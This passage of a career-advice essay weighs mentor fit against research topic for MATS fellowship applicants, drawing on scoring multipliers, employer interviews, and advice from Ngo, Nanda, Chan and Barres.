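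MATS chose these multipliers by judgment and later tested them against the streams' own rankings. It tried other values, found that none predicted the rankings much better, and called the current ones essentially optimal. That is a little generous, since several other values, including ones with a smaller discount, might have done just as well. The test also covered only people who had already passed the cut, so it mostly left out the applicants the discount had hurt.

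Relevant experience seems to count for more in some areas than in others. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* compared the applicants whom streams ranked with those they didn't. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, applicants who scored one standard deviation higher on relevant research skills had about 2.2 times the odds of being ranked. The figure was about 1.3 in streams on controlling and overseeing AI systems, and 1.1 in streams that test models for dangerous capabilities. Mathematical skill was an even stronger predictor in interpretability, at about 3.2 times the odds. These estimates are rough because streams in each area ranked no more than 60 people. The research score also combines research quality with relevance, so the effect of relevance alone could be smaller.

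The summer 2024 applicant who had 12 interviews noticed a similar preference. Mentors seemed most interested in a benchmark for removing dangerous knowledge from AI models and in tests of how well models act on their own, which the applicant had worked on at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They asked much less about software engineering or a survey paper on AI deception. The applicant came away thinking that machine learning research close to a mentor's interests mattered much more than other kinds of experience.

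But all of this concerns an applicant's past work, not how exciting a topic sounds. If the most exciting stream is far from anything the applicant has done, the multiplier is a reason to apply elsewhere. It also doesn't help anyone choose between two offers, because by then both mentors have decided that the applicant's background is good enough.

### How long a topic lasts

A fellow may work on a topic for much longer than 12 weeks. In a guide for summer applicants, MATS (2026) estimates that the extension makes up about 60% of the time fellows spend in the programme, since about three quarters of them continue. For every 100 fellows, the main programme takes 1,200 weeks, and 75 six-month extensions add 1,950. If the extensions lasted 12 months, their share would be about three quarters.

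A mentor's availability also probably matters less during the extension, because MATS expects fellows to work with a lot of autonomy by then. Some fellows still find this stage hard. After the spring 2024 extension, equal shares of fellows reported that their output had fallen short of, met or exceeded their initial goals. MATS responded by considering more help from research managers.

Papers and references remain useful after the extension ends, and both are tied to a research area to some extent. A paper on interpretability helps more with applications for interpretability jobs than with an application to a policy think-tank. References seem to carry over between areas better. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Technical organisations were short of senior researchers who could supervise others, and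 each of those researchers could take on only a few juniors before the quality of supervision fell. The organisations therefore preferred to hire people who needed little supervision, and they most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate or the word of a colleague who had done so.

These employers think a useful reference covers research taste, speed, communication and independence, all of which a fellow can show on almost any topic. Specific expertise sometimes helps. For example, AI companies sometimes consider outside candidates for safety research because those candidates know how to evaluate language models. But the interviewees also recommended broad exposure to the field, including forecasting and the economics of computing power, and someone who specialises very early could miss this.

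One forecast is that demand for junior people who mainly carry out technical work will fall within two to five years, as AI does more of it, and that demand for research taste and strategic judgment will grow. If this is right, a fellow should want a mentor who lets them make real decisions, even if another stream has a more fashionable topic. But the forecast only summarizes impressions from interviews, and a reader who asked how MATS's similar 2024 report had held up was told that MATS hadn't expressly checked.

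Areas change too, sometimes while people are still training for them. MATS reports that since mid-2024 Nanda has become more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability, which aims at a deep understanding of how networks work. He now does less basic science and more work on practical problems, such as monitoring AI systems for harmful behaviour, and will use simpler methods when they work, including reading a model's written reasoning. Someone who had picked his stream for ambitious interpretability would have had more trouble adapting than someone who had picked it for his supervision. Still, Nanda moved within interpretability, and much of what his earlier fellows learned must still be useful. His change is a good reason not to get attached to a particular research question, but a weaker reason to avoid specialising in a field.

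### Governance research

Ngo advises newcomers to technical alignment to find the best mentor they can. For governance research, which studies how governments and companies should manage AI, *AGI safety career advice* recommends that they pick one relevant topic and try to become an expert on it. Ngo lists about two dozen topics on which he wished there were a world expert, such as detecting hidden data centres, inspecting AI models on site and finding the gaps in US export controls. He thought it very plausible that someone with no background could, within six months, write something that added to what people knew about how one of these topics relates to AI governance.

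He advises starting narrow because broad strategic research goes badly without detailed knowledge of something. In three months, a newcomer studying how the world should govern AI will probably repeat what others have said, while one studying how inspectors could check a data centre may well find something new. A fellow who follows this advice has a strong reason to look at topics first, since a kind and attentive mentor with no particular subject could leave them without an area of expertise.

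Ngo adds that people needn't stick with their choice. He mainly wants them to have something concrete to investigate and branch out from. That makes finding the right topic less important than having one, and a mentor's topic would work as well as the fellow's own. He was writing in 2023, so other people may have since filled some of the gaps on his list.

Policy jobs are different. The employers Teichman interviewed said that many technically strong candidates don't understand how government works, such as which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. They thought people learn much of this from mentorships and internships in government rather than from reading, and that working inside a real policy process was far more valuable than finishing a policy project alone. This evidence is weaker because Teichman spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical research.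 But it suggests that people who want to work in government should look for a mentor who knows the institutions, and that they can worry less about the project's topic.

### What the mentor knows

Much of a mentor's help is specific to their own area, so fit and topic partly overlap. How much specialist knowledge a mentor needs depends on the field, and two commenters on Douglas's post disagreed about a related point. One suggested that fellows should be able to explain their project to any other MATS fellow or mentor in about three minutes, including its motivation and what would count as success. In this commenter's view, a project that took longer to explain was probably too vague or too obscure. The other thought this would be bad advice in interpretability, where people need to know a lot of existing theory to understand many of the good projects. On a topic like that, a friendly mentor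 from another area couldn't reliably tell a good idea from a bad one.

Fellows seldom face a hard choice between fit and topic, since most mentors offer projects in their own area. Fellows who bring their own idea are at greater risk if they pick the mentor who seems most pleasant to work with. They may get encouragement every week and learn only from outside reviewers that the idea wasn't new.

Some of what a mentor teaches may be useful well beyond the mentor's own topic. *What does a great mentor actually give you?* (2026) discusses a study of scientists' students, in which those who moved on to topics of their own did better than those who stayed with their mentor's. The essay advises learning the mentor's way of working and applying it to a different question. But the study was observational, and the students who left may have been more capable or more confident to begin with. A fellow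 also has much less time than a scientist building a career. Leaving the mentor's topic in week three means losing most of the specialist help that the fellowship offers, so it makes more sense to switch topics afterwards.

### Importance and motivation

Some topics probably reduce the risks from AI far more than others. Ngo describes research as heavy-tailed, with a small number of projects and directions producing most of the value. He thought the most promising alignment research was in interpretability, mathematical theory, and scalable oversight, which uses capable AI models to help people judge AI's work. If he is right about the heavy tail, even an excellent mentor would not make a fellow's research useful in a hopeless area.

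It is hard to know which areas are hopeless. About a year after Ngo put interpretability on his list, Nanda lost some of his faith in its ambitious form. When specialists revise their views this quickly, newcomers have little reason to trust their own rankings. Ngo suggests they look for the basic reason to expect a direction to work, and be wary if complicated mathematics or algorithms seem to be hiding the lack of one. If personal fit matters more than most other differences between safety jobs, as he believes, an applicant can reject a topic that seems pointless without worrying much about which of two sensible topics is more important.

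A first project may also be worth more as training than for its results. The commenter under Douglas's post who thought students overvalue ambitious projects suggested repeating a published experiment and analysing more carefully what happens when the network's design changes. Such a project is unglamorous, but it can quickly make someone an expert on a small subject. The commenter would take it as a good sign if a mentor proposed one.

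Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher who had talked with MATS fellows and other newcomers in 2022, replied that new graduate students tend to make the opposite mistake of not being ambitious enough. Chan had made it too, and thought that one cause was the need for a paper to get into a top programme. But Chan agreed that many early MATS fellows had been too ambitious. These are two people's impressions, and they disagree about graduate students. They agree about fellows, however, so the applicants most likely to be put off by an easy project may be the ones who would learn most from it.

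Topic can also matter for motivation. Professor Mohamed Noor and PhD student Caiti Heil discussed how to choose a supervisor in *Mentor vs. Monolith* (2012). Noor thought it obviously crucial to pick a laboratory whose research "really excites you", because a student will work on it for years. He added that the personal side of training matters too, since some students want a lot of structure and others want to work things out alone. His reason for emphasizing topic applies less to a fellowship, which is much shorter.

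The neurobiologist Ben Barres gave what is probably the best reply in *How to pick a graduate advisor* (2013). He had seen students who had loved science since childhood leave graduate school demoralised, their passion for it gone. He argued that the key for most students was to choose a good research mentor. Barres relied on long experience rather than data, but it is hard to dismiss his point that students may lose their enthusiasm for a topic under bad supervision.

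The fellow who joined Team Shard in early 2026 estimated that most fellows worked 10 to 12 hours a day on weekdays, and several more at the weekend. The fellow found it easy to work hard because they believed that advanced AI would go badly by default, and anyone could feel the same urgency in almost any stream.

### New researchers and specialists

Among applicants to the empirical track, a software engineer who has done very little research might score 20 out of 100 for research skills, while someone finishing a PhD on interpretability might score 90. If both apply to streams far from their experience, the multiplier lowers the engineer's total score by 4 points and the PhD student's by 18, so the engineer loses little by applying widely.

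The engineer also has more to gain from a good supervisor. Employers can rarely spare senior staff to train beginners, so a fellowship may be the engineer's best chance of close supervision for some time. The mentor's reference would also matter more. The Team Shard fellow, who had no PhD or formal research experience, thought earning a good reference was a far better use of time than applying for jobs during the programme. The fellow expected a reference to make less difference to people who were already established. For someone in the engineer's position, a topic usually only needs to be interesting enough. The main exception is governance research, where even a beginner should try to leave with a subject of their own.

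For the PhD student, topic should usually come first. They can judge whether a research question is promising and whether a mentor's papers are any good, and they can work for a week without help. They need criticism from someone who knows the area at least as well as they do, and a more attentive mentor in another field couldn't give them that. They would still have reason to turn down a specialist who never reads drafts.

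The choice changes if the PhD student wants to leave interpretability, say for AI control. They would keep their general research skills, but would have to learn a new literature and would find it harder to spot weak ideas. They should look for much the same things in a mentor as the engineer should, and expect their application to score lower because of the move.
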